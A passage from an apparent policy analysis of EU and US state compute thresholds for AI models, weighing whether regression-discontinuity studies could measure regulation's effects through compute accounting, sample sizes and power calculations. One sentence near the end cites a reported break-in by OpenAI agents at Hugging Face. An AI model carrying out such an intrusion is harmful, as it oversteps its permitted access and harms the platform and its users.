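| EU, 10^23 FLOP | Model probably counts as general-purpose: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Model | Fuzzy |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Model | Fuzzy |
| California, 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Developer, though some duties apply to each model | Sharp |
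| California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, risk assessments | Developer | Sharp |
| New York, the same two lines, from January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Developer | Sharp |
| Illinois, large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Developer | Sharp |

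### The two European lines

The lower EU threshold helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose", meaning that it can do many different tasks competently. The number comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the AI Act itself. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based the figure on eight models with around one billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

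The 10^23 FLOP cutoff is fuzzy because training compute alone doesn't determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be. The guidelines also don't bind providers, the Act's term for those who put models on the EU market, although the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

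The Act itself sets the upper threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above that, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, the danger of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

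A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source license can skip most of the documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, does not need a representative there, but it loses these exemptions when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Crossing the threshold therefore changes more for open-source models than for others, and an RD that pooled open-source and other models would average two different treatments.

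Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that they will. Because providers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. They report the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. Providers do not have to report models below the threshold, so these records cannot supply the comparison group for an RD.

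### Exceptions on both sides of 10^25

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing, for instance with benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because safeguards reduce a risk that the model still poses. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end only if it accepts the argument.

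Under the Commission's guidelines, officials will consider how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25. Rebuttals are therefore most likely to succeed just above the threshold, which is where an RD needs crossing it to change a developer's duties. Rebuttals should also become easier over time, because the standard for "most advanced" rises every year and a model slightly above a fixed 10^25 falls further behind it.

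The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, benchmark results and how many businesses use the model. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Suppose that 90 percent of models just above 10^25 keep the classification and the Commission designates 5 percent of those just below. Crossing the line would then raise the probability of the extra duties by 85 percentage points, and a fuzzy RD would divide the jump in outcomes by 0.85.

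Two other provisions weaken the contrast between providers above and below the line. Those below it can voluntarily adopt the systemic-risk commitments in the EU's code of practice. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so a researcher who ignored release dates would count some models as fully regulated too early.

### Enforcement since August 2026

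The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalize violations for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Outcomes from the first year would therefore show the effect of duties without penalties, which may be much smaller than the effect with penalties.

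The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so smaller developers risk losing a larger share of their turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 15 percent of turnover.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions, so the 10^25 threshold already affects how closely officials scrutinize a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and what they changed in response.

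### Pressure to raise the EU cutoff

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the 10^25 compute cutoff in Article 51 unchanged. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, delays the rules for high-risk AI systems and reduces paperwork for smaller companies. Its changes, set out in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), include none to Articles 51 through 55.

The Commission can change the 10^25 cutoff without a new law, through a delegated act. France and Germany had pushed for a higher cutoff to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the cutoff among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But it had not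 committed to a change by April, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the cutoff within months. No delegated act changing the cutoff appears to have followed.

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends using the cutoff to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising it regularly. A higher cutoff would reduce the burden on ordinary developers but also leave fewer models near it to study. Developers would know of each change in advance, because the European Parliament and the member states have at least three months to object to a delegated act.

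California's cutoff is harder to move, because the state's yearly review of the definitions can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Two ways to count operations

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can estimate training compute from its hardware or from the design of the model. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that speed they achieve. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed, just above the 10^25 threshold, and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 38 percent, just below it.

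The other method counts the operations that the model's architecture requires. For some large language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model trains on. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The shortcut is for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters each time, and for those it would give too high a figure.

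Either way, all operations count equally, regardless of the precision of the numbers involved. Chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, so two runs with the same chips, duration and cost can have very different operation totals.

### The 30 percent margin

Providers can use any method if, in their best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A provider that reports 8.0 × 10^24 has met this standard if the true total is between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The margin doesn't move the legal line, but it means that an honest estimate can put a model on the wrong side of it. This can happen whenever the estimate is between

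10^25 / 1.3 = 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 / 0.7 = 1.43 × 10^25

To be certain which side of the threshold each model is on, a researcher could drop every model in that range, as in a doughnut design. The nearest remaining models on opposite sides would then differ in compute by a factor of nearly two. At the fourfold annual growth in Heim and Koessler's figures, leading developers' training compute grows by that factor in a little over five months, so the larger models would often be newer as well.

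### Which computation counts

The EU counts training compute differently for its two thresholds. For the lower threshold, only computation that directly updates the model's parameters counts. For the 10^25 threshold, providers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
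| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded data | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Earlier training of a model whose parameters the new model takes over | Yes |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the new one | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

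Synthetic data is training material that another AI model produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts toward training compute, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The computation used to generate public synthetic data is exempt, partly because providers may not be able to tell the data from other public text.

The exemption for teacher models matters most in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, using it to generate private training data took 2 × 10^24, and training the smaller model took 6 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, even though the model depends on about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP of computation. If the developer had instead further trained the teacher itself, the teacher's original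 training would have counted in full.

Counting the compute used to train a teacher model could place a small, weak model in the systemic-risk category because it learned from a large one. Leaving it out can give a capable model a low total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all compute that directly updates a released model's parameters, with exclusions based on clear criteria. They also note that compute from the main training run predicts capability less well than it used to, partly because developers now rely more on synthetic data and give models more time to compute answers.

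An RD can still be valid if compute is a poor predictor of capability, just as the inspection study could be valid with a poor risk score. The bigger problem is that a developer can choose a training method that lowers its official total. Two models with the same total may then differ in ways that depend on how much their developers wanted to avoid the rule.

A model's total training compute can also rise after release, because the Commission treats a provider's later changes as part of the same model. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP that later receives another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training crosses the threshold at that point. A researcher would need to know the model's total on each date and assign outcomes from before the crossing to the unregulated side.

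### Models modified by another company

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant cutoff, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

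A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties, even if it used less than 10^25 FLOP itself. The running variable is a ratio that depends partly on how much compute another company used. Like the 10^23 line, the one-third figure is only an indicator, so the cutoff is fuzzy. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications were likely to reach it, which would leave an RD with almost no cases above the cutoff.

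### Figures that developers supply

The Commission relies on providers to report their own training compute, and a provider that reports nothing may escape notice. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, three nonprofit organizations warn that the most demanding duties depend on these reports and urge the EU to build the capacity to check them.

Erben and colleagues discuss several checks. Officials could compare the hardware estimate with the architecture estimate, since a false total would have to fit both. They could also monitor large computing clusters for undeclared runs and protect employees who expose false figures. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has already launched a tool for whistleblowers.

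Social security records exposed the understated French head counts, but no comparable public record exists for training compute. California does not require developers to publish their totals, so outsiders often have to estimate them from what a company reveals about its chips or data.

### The 10^26 line in US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies or people that have trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. The statute sets no error margin and does not specify how to count compute used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model.

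A developer above the compute threshold cannot rebut its status as a frontier developer, and no official can designate a model below the threshold as a frontier model. The cutoff is therefore sharp in law, although uncertainty about which compute to count could make it less sharp in practice. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and let employees raise concerns about catastrophic risks without retaliation.

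A frontier developer has heavier duties if it is "large", meaning that it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a company can't avoid these duties by splitting itself up. A separate RD among frontier developers could use revenue as the running variable, but it would estimate only the effect of the extra duties, not of the whole law.

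Because SB 53 regulates developers, comparing individual models could be misleading. Suppose a large company has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another with 9 × 10^25. The second model is below the threshold, but its developer already has a safety framework and protects whistleblowers. If those measures make both models safer, the difference between the models understates the law's effect. Comparing companies avoids this problem but leaves far fewer cases.

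New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 instead required both 10^26 operations and a computing cost of more than $100 million, and it also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. That version would have covered some of the smaller models that the EU's count leaves out. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles California's law but also requires independent audits.

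From January 2027, a large developer that operates in all three states will have to follow all three laws. An RD based on their shared cutoffs would estimate the laws' combined effect. Adding New York's duties may change little for developers that already follow California's, so a small change at the cutoff in 2027 would not show that New York's requirements are ineffective on their own.

### Federal cutoffs, past and proposed

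The 10^26 figure in the state laws first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to tell the federal government about their plans to train models above that cutoff, their measures to protect those models from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order set a lower cutoff of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

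President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers had probably trained few models, if any, above 10^26 operations by then, so researchers have almost none to compare with models below the threshold.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing program before releasing a system above that threshold. More recent proposals, including the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None of these three was law in early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws. If Congress also chose 10^26, an RD at that threshold would estimate the combined effect of federal and state duties.

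## Could a compute cutoff reveal what AI regulation achieves?

A regression discontinuity at a compute cutoff would have trouble showing whether AI rules work, even if no developer scaled back a training run to avoid regulation. A researcher would have a few dozen models at most, and the law requires safety records mainly from the models above the cutoff. Li and Singleton, by comparison, had about 26,000 records near OSHA's injury cutoff, and every workplace had answered the same survey.

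### How many models are near the cutoffs

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 models that developers probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The newest models on the list are from mid-2025. Epoch gives compute figures for 25 of the 33. Nine of those figures are less than twice the cutoff, and 14 are no more than three times the cutoff.

A slightly older Epoch table, *Compute-intensive models*, has 15 entries below the cutoff within a factor of two and 25 within a factor of three. Some are versions of the same model. For example, the table lists Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, an adaptation of it by NVIDIA and another by AI Singapore. Counting each large training run once leaves about 11 models within a factor of two and 19 within a factor of three.

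Even fewer models are near the 10^26 cutoff in the US state laws. Epoch's list has four models within a factor of two below the cutoff and nine within a factor of three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is the only model within a factor of two above it, and no others are within a factor of three. The only other listed model above the cutoff, xAI's Grok-3, used 4.6 times the cutoff amount.

None of the models near 10^25 on these lists can yet be used to measure what the EU's duties achieve, because their developers released them before August 2025 and have until August 2027 to comply. The counts are useful for estimating how many cases a few years of AI development produce, but a study of the duties would have to collect new cases.

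### The smallest effect a study could detect

A standard formula converts the number of cases into the smallest effect that a study would probably find:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of models above and below the cutoff, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much similar models differ. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

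The last column of the table expresses each effect as the share of models below the cutoff that the average model above it would have to outperform, assuming that safety scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Models above | Models below | Smallest detectable effect | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, within a factor of two | 9 | 11 | 1.3σ | 90% |
| 10^25, within a factor of three | 14 | 19 | 1.0σ | 84% |
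| 10^26, within a factor of two | 1 | 4 | 3.1σ | 99.9% |
| 10^26, within a factor of three | 1 | 9 | 3.0σ | 99.8% |
| Hypothetical | 8 | 8 | 1.4σ | 92% |
| Hypothetical | 200 | 200 | 0.28σ | 61% |

Suppose that models just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold comply with 40 percent of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If a study compared nine models above the threshold with 11 below it, the rule would have to cut that rate by about 19 points, to 21 percent, for the study to have a good chance of detecting the effect. With 200 models on each side, a cut of about 4 points would be enough.

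These figures are optimistic because they come from comparing averages. Fitting a line on each side, as RD studies normally do, doubles the standard error if cases are evenly spread and equally weighted. The smallest detectable effect in the first row then becomes 2.5σ.

With very few cases, a researcher can use an exact test that reshuffles the labels "regulated" and "unregulated". Suppose three companies are just above 10^26 and three just below. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The study would reach 0.05 only if all three regulated companies did better than all three unregulated ones. A two-sided test, which also allows for the rule making things worse, could not produce a p-value below 0.10. With one company above the cutoff and four below, the one-sided minimum is 1/5, or 0.20.

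A large database does not help if most of its entries are far from the cutoff, so Swartzentruber and Kaizar propose measuring an RD study's size by the number of cases near the cutoff instead of the total sample. Epoch tracks more than 3,700 models, but only about 20 are within a factor of two of 10^25 FLOP.

### Forecasts of more models

The number of cases will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many users.

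Since then, the largest training runs seem to have grown more slowly than the 4.6-fold a year that Epoch's main projection assumed. A 2026 Epoch AI summary still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving a model after its main training run. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its main run than GPT-4.5 did. An Epoch analyst quoted in the article did not expect a new main run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

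Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers are on course for 30 models above 10^26. Epoch's list had two in mid-2025, and Grok 4 soon became the third, but leading developers now publish less about their training than they used to. Growth looks stronger near 10^25, because Bertuzzi reported that tens of new models were on their way.

A cutoff that rises with the technology would never build up so many cases. Kumar and Manning calculate that a cutoff set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year, and not all of those would be close to the cutoff.

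### Models that may be on the wrong side

Outsiders often can't tell which side of a compute cutoff a model is on. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates, and even the best grade, "Confident", means the figure is within a factor of three of the truth. A model recorded at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could have used as little as 6 × 10^24.

Some developers give a figure, but it doesn't always show which side of the cutoff a model falls on. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25 FLOP, which is the cutoff itself. For its next model, Inflection-2.5, the company said only that it had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Epoch calculated 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP from its own estimate for GPT-4, which is below the cutoff. It then recorded the model at 10^25 because it outperformed Inflection-2 and had probably used at least as much compute.

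When a developer discloses nothing useful, Epoch can estimate compute from test scores. For models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which is above the EU cutoff of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes are below the cutoff, though it cannot confidently rule out that they are above it.

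Misplaced models make a rule look weaker than it is. If a share m of the models on each side belongs on the other, and the mistakes are random, then

measured difference = (1 − 2m) × true difference

If a quarter of the models are placed on the wrong side of the cutoff, the measured difference is half the true one, and the study needs four times as many models to detect it. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by collecting compute totals from developers on both sides of the cutoff.

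### Incidents that only one side must report

The rules are meant to prevent serious incidents, but these are too rare to be a good statistical measure of the rules' effect. If 2 percent of models near the cutoff would cause a serious incident in a given year, and the rule halved that to 1 percent, a study would need about 2,300 models on each side of the cutoff to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

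The records are also lopsided, because the duty to report incidents applies only above the line. The number in a regulator's files depends on three things:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share reported

Suppose 100 models above the cutoff have 10 incidents a year in total, and so do 100 models below it. Developers above the cutoff have to monitor for incidents, so they notice nine and report all nine. Developers below it notice six, and three become public. The regulated models then appear to have three times as many incidents, although they are equally safe. If the rule halved incidents above the cutoff, there would be 4.5 recorded incidents above it and 3 below, and the rule would still look harmful. It would have to prevent more than two-thirds of incidents to look beneficial.

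A researcher could count only events that become known whatever the developer does, such as a break-in that the victim reports. Johnson did something similar, using deaths and very serious accidents to check the effect of OSHA's press releases. But victims of a cyberattack often cannot tell which model the attacker used, and a narrower definition leaves fewer events to count.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the Commission's questions could be very informative about those two companies. According to Uuk, the answers should also cover whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. But they don't provide comparable information about developers below the cutoff.

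### Outcomes that can be measured on both sides

A better outcome would be one that someone outside the company can measure the same way for every model, such as resistance to misuse. A testing team could give each model the same 500 requests for help with crimes or cyberattacks, some of them disguised, and record how often the model provides usable help. The developer's reporting duties would not affect the score.

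Testing each model more thoroughly can't replace testing more models. If a model complies with 40 percent of such requests, testing it on 500 of them estimates that rate with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the true rates vary across models with a standard deviation of 15 points, the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(15² + 2.2²) ≈ 15.2 points. Measuring every model perfectly would reduce that only to 15.

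Refusal rates can also mislead, because a weak model can agree to help build a weapon and then produce nonsense, while a stronger model that agrees less often may do more damage. Testers therefore need to score whether the answer would help. They should also keep some questions secret, because a developer can train a model to refuse the published ones.

Published safety evaluations are easier to count. A researcher can check every developer's website for test results and note what they cover. But EU law requires evaluations above the cutoff, so a jump there would mainly show that developers comply. Whether the tests make a model safer depends on what the developer does with the results. Developers run and report many of these tests themselves, which is why the open letter that Uuk summarizes calls for outside checks on the results too.

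Security is harder to compare from outside. The EU's duties include protecting models against theft, which depends on access controls, staff vetting and the design of data centers. An inspector could score every company on these with the same checklist, but companies below the cutoff don't have to admit inspectors. Those that volunteer are likely to have better security than those that refuse, which would make the unregulated group look more secure than it is.

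### Companies with models on both sides

As in the California example, duties that apply to a company's largest model can also make its smaller ones safer, which hides part of the rule's effect. Near the EU cutoff, this overlap would have been common in the recent past. Of the 11 training runs just below 10^25, six came from companies that also have a model above it on Epoch's list: two from Meta and one each from Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Write k for the share of models below the line that belong to such companies, and s for the share of the rule's benefit that carries over to them. Then

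measured jump = true effect × (1 − k × s)

If k is 6/11 and s is 80 percent, the jump at the cutoff is 56 percent of the true effect, so the study would need about three times as many models to detect the jump as it would to detect the full effect.

Dropping the six models would avoid this problem but leave five models below the line, from Alibaba, Amazon, China Telecom, DeepSeek and Reka AI. Comparing these with the models above the line would partly mean comparing different companies operating under different national laws.

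Shared ownership also means that 200 models provide less evidence than 200 independent cases. If each company contributes m models and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the number of models has to be divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 200 models on each side of the line, ten from each of 20 companies, and a correlation of 0.5 between models from the same company, the divisor is 5.5, so the 200 models on each side count as about 36 independent ones. If no company has models on both sides, the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.28σ to about 0.66σ.

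Comparing companies instead of models would leave even fewer cases. Only Anthropic and xAI had a model with estimated training compute above 10^26 on Epoch's mid-2025 list. More companies have probably crossed that threshold since, but companies that can afford such a training run are likely to remain far fewer than the models they release.

### The same compute in different years

According to Epoch's 2025 projections, better algorithms increase what a given amount of compute can achieve by an estimated factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of about 6 to 150. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could therefore match a 2023 model trained with anywhere from 6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

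On the existing lists, models just below the line are generally newer than those just above it. The median release date was March 2024 for the nine models just above 10^25 and July 2024 for the 11 just below. In those four and a half months, methods would have become between 1.25 and 1.9 times as efficient, enough to cancel much of the difference in compute. A study should therefore compare models from the same year or adjust for release dates.

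Even among models released in the same year, compute predicts capability only loosely. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, but it scores 147 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, while GPT-5 scores 150. This doesn't necessarily invalidate an RD, but with so few models, those above and below the cutoff could differ in capability by chance, and that difference could look like an effect of the rule. Researchers would therefore want to adjust for a capability score like Epoch's.

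Researchers would also need to adjust for how developers release their models. Six of the 11 models just below 10^25 have open weights, so anyone can download their parameters, compared with only one of the eight just above it in the older Epoch table. Chance could produce a gap of that size in such small groups, but the gap would still distort the comparison. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so models above the line might resist misuse better for a reason unrelated to their legal duties.

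### Effects on the most advanced models

Even a study that overcame these problems would show only whether the EU's duties make models near the 10^25 FLOP cutoff safer. The largest known training run used about 50 times that much compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used twice the cutoff, so the study would describe models trained with roughly as much compute as the leading models of that time.

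The incidents that most worry officials involve newer systems. According to Uuk, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has warned that incidents like the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are likely to recur. The open letter cites the latest models' ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. If Kumar and Manning are right, nearly half of the models above 10^25 in 2028 will also be above 10^26, and an RD at the EU cutoff would not measure the regulation's effect on those larger models.

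The effect on the most advanced models could be smaller or larger than the effect near the cutoff. Their developers already run extensive safety tests, partly to protect their reputations, so a legal duty might change little, whereas a small developer that has just crossed 10^25 FLOP may never have tested for dangerous capabilities. But the effect could be larger because tests can find more dangerous capabilities in a more capable model, and blocking a harmful answer matters more if the answer would have worked. In the OSHA results, the estimate near the cutoff was about twice the one from the lottery, which is a reason not to assume that the effect is constant.

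A result at 10^25 would directly inform one decision, whether to move the cutoff a little. If the duties achieve nothing for models just above the cutoff, the Commission could exempt those models with little loss of safety. Raising the cutoff to 10^26 is a larger step because it would also exempt models trained with several times as much compute as those in the study.

The largest known training run is only about five times the US state laws' cutoff of 10^26, so an effect at that cutoff would be more informative about the most advanced models. But far fewer training runs are near it.

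### What a feasible study would look like

Regulators could help most by testing models on both sides of the cutoff themselves. The EU's AI Office, for example, could give the same misuse tests to every model whose training compute is within a factor of three of 10^25 FLOP, both at release and every year afterward. It could test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. It could test the others through ordinary paid access, though it would learn less about their security. This would measure the same outcome for every model, and the results would be useful even if the comparison at the cutoff proved inconclusive. If the office could afford in-depth tests for only some models, it could choose at random among those near the cutoff, as in a tie-breaker design, which would also show what the tests achieve.

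Pooling models over several years would then add cases. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 implies between 70 and 273 new models above 10^25, after subtracting the 33 on Epoch's list, which came too early to include. If the share within a factor of two of the threshold stays at 9 in 25, between 25 and 98 of the new models would fall in that range. With equally many models just below the threshold, the smallest effect the study could detect would be 0.8σ with 25 models on each side and 0.4σ with 98, before allowing for companies that own several models.

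If each company contributes five models with a correlation of 0.5, those figures rise to 1.4σ and 0.7σ. Adjusting for capability, release date and open weights would lower them to about 1.0σ and 0.5σ if these factors explain half of the variation between models. In the misuse example, a standard deviation of 15 points means the rule would have to cut compliance with harmful requests by 7 to 15 points. That effect is large but conceivable, particularly for developers that did little testing before. The estimate would be an average over years in which both the models and enforcement were changing.

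The older models could serve as a check, since duties that did not yet apply could not have caused a jump at 10^25 among them. But with nine of these models above the threshold and 11 below, only a very large jump would be detectable. A difference-in-discontinuities design, which subtracts the old jump from the new one, would raise the smallest detectable effect in the most favorable case from 0.4σ to 1.3σ, because most of the noise would come from the 20 old models.

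Developers could not have chosen a side of the cutoff for training runs planned before the cutoffs were public, but hardly any of those runs are usable. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 (Erben and colleagues), and its duties for these models began 20 months later. The largest runs last about 100 days, so a run planned before the agreement would normally have produced a model long before the duties began. The exceptions are old models still on the European market in August 2027, when they too must comply. Of the models within a factor of two of 10^25, seven above the line and two below came out by March 2024, early enough that their developers had probably planned them without knowing the cutoff. Developers will probably have withdrawn most of these nine by August 2027, and even if all were still available, a study of them could detect only effects of 2.2σ or more.

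The idea is more promising for a future cutoff. Before announcing one, a regulator could ask developers for the compute budgets of their planned runs. Researchers could then group models by those budgets instead of the totals developers later reported, much as Iliev grouped companies by their 2002 share values.

Any revision of an existing cutoff would also help. If the Commission raised its cutoff from 10^25 to 10^26, 23 of the 25 models with estimates on Epoch's list would fall between the two and lose their extra duties. Testers could measure the same models before and after the change, which would remove lasting differences between models. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8 across models, the standard deviation of the change is √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.63σ. With 23 models in the range and 23 outside it, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.5σ, compared with 0.8σ from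 a single round of tests.

A revision would also create a brief period in which developers could not have sorted around the new line, because they would have trained the existing models before they knew where it would be. But the study would measure the effect of removing duties. A company that has already built a testing program may keep it when the law no longer requires one, so safety might not change even if the duties had improved it a great deal when they began. To detect such a lasting effect, researchers would have to compare new developers that enter the range after the change with those that entered before it.

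The EU's lower cutoff, at 10^23 FLOP, offers the best chance of a large sample. Epoch counted at least 324 models above it in May 2025. Providers of models above the cutoff generally have to publish a summary of their training data, and anyone can check whether a model on either side has one. With 100 models on each side, a study could detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share of models with a published summary. The result would concern only transparency in small models, and the design would be fuzzy.

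## Do AI developers keep models below compute cutoffs?

A study of models near a compute cutoff would mislead if some developers had stayed below it to avoid the rule. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that unnamed observers worry SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", where companies might stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, warns that developers could game compute cutoffs instead of reducing risks.

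These are predictions, and neither publication gives an example. No published study appears to have shown AI models bunching at a compute cutoff.

Both publications also underestimate how many models had already exceeded the cutoffs. Brookings said no existing model had reached 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, which xAI released seven months before California's governor signed the law, took 4.6 × 10^26. Cohere thought in July 2024 that no existing model was likely to meet the cutoffs then in law, although GPT-4 had probably passed the EU's cutoff in 2023. The error matters because a developer that has already exceeded a cutoff usually has less to gain by staying below it next time.

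Different forms of avoidance could also leave different patterns in the data. If a developer trains a smaller model to stay below the cutoff, there is one more model below it and one fewer above it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) say in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that unclear counting rules create loopholes. A developer could then report less compute without changing the model, much as some French firms declared 49 employees when they had more. Kumar and Manning raise the possibility that the rules make companies less willing to release models above the cutoff. Models would then be missing above the cutoff with no surplus below it, and a researcher looking only for a cluster would miss the effect.

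### What a developer would save by stopping short

In the notch model, a party stops at the cutoff if the profit it gives up is smaller than the cost of complying. To apply this to a training run, a researcher needs to know how fast profit falls when a developer uses less compute than it would like.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, gives a common rule of thumb, that each equal step up in performance takes about ten times as much compute. Suppose a model's commercial value follows the same pattern. At the developer's preferred size, another 1 percent of compute is worth exactly what it costs, which is 1 percent of the training bill, S. The loss from a slightly smaller run is then about

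loss ≈ (S/2) × (ln(c/c\*))²

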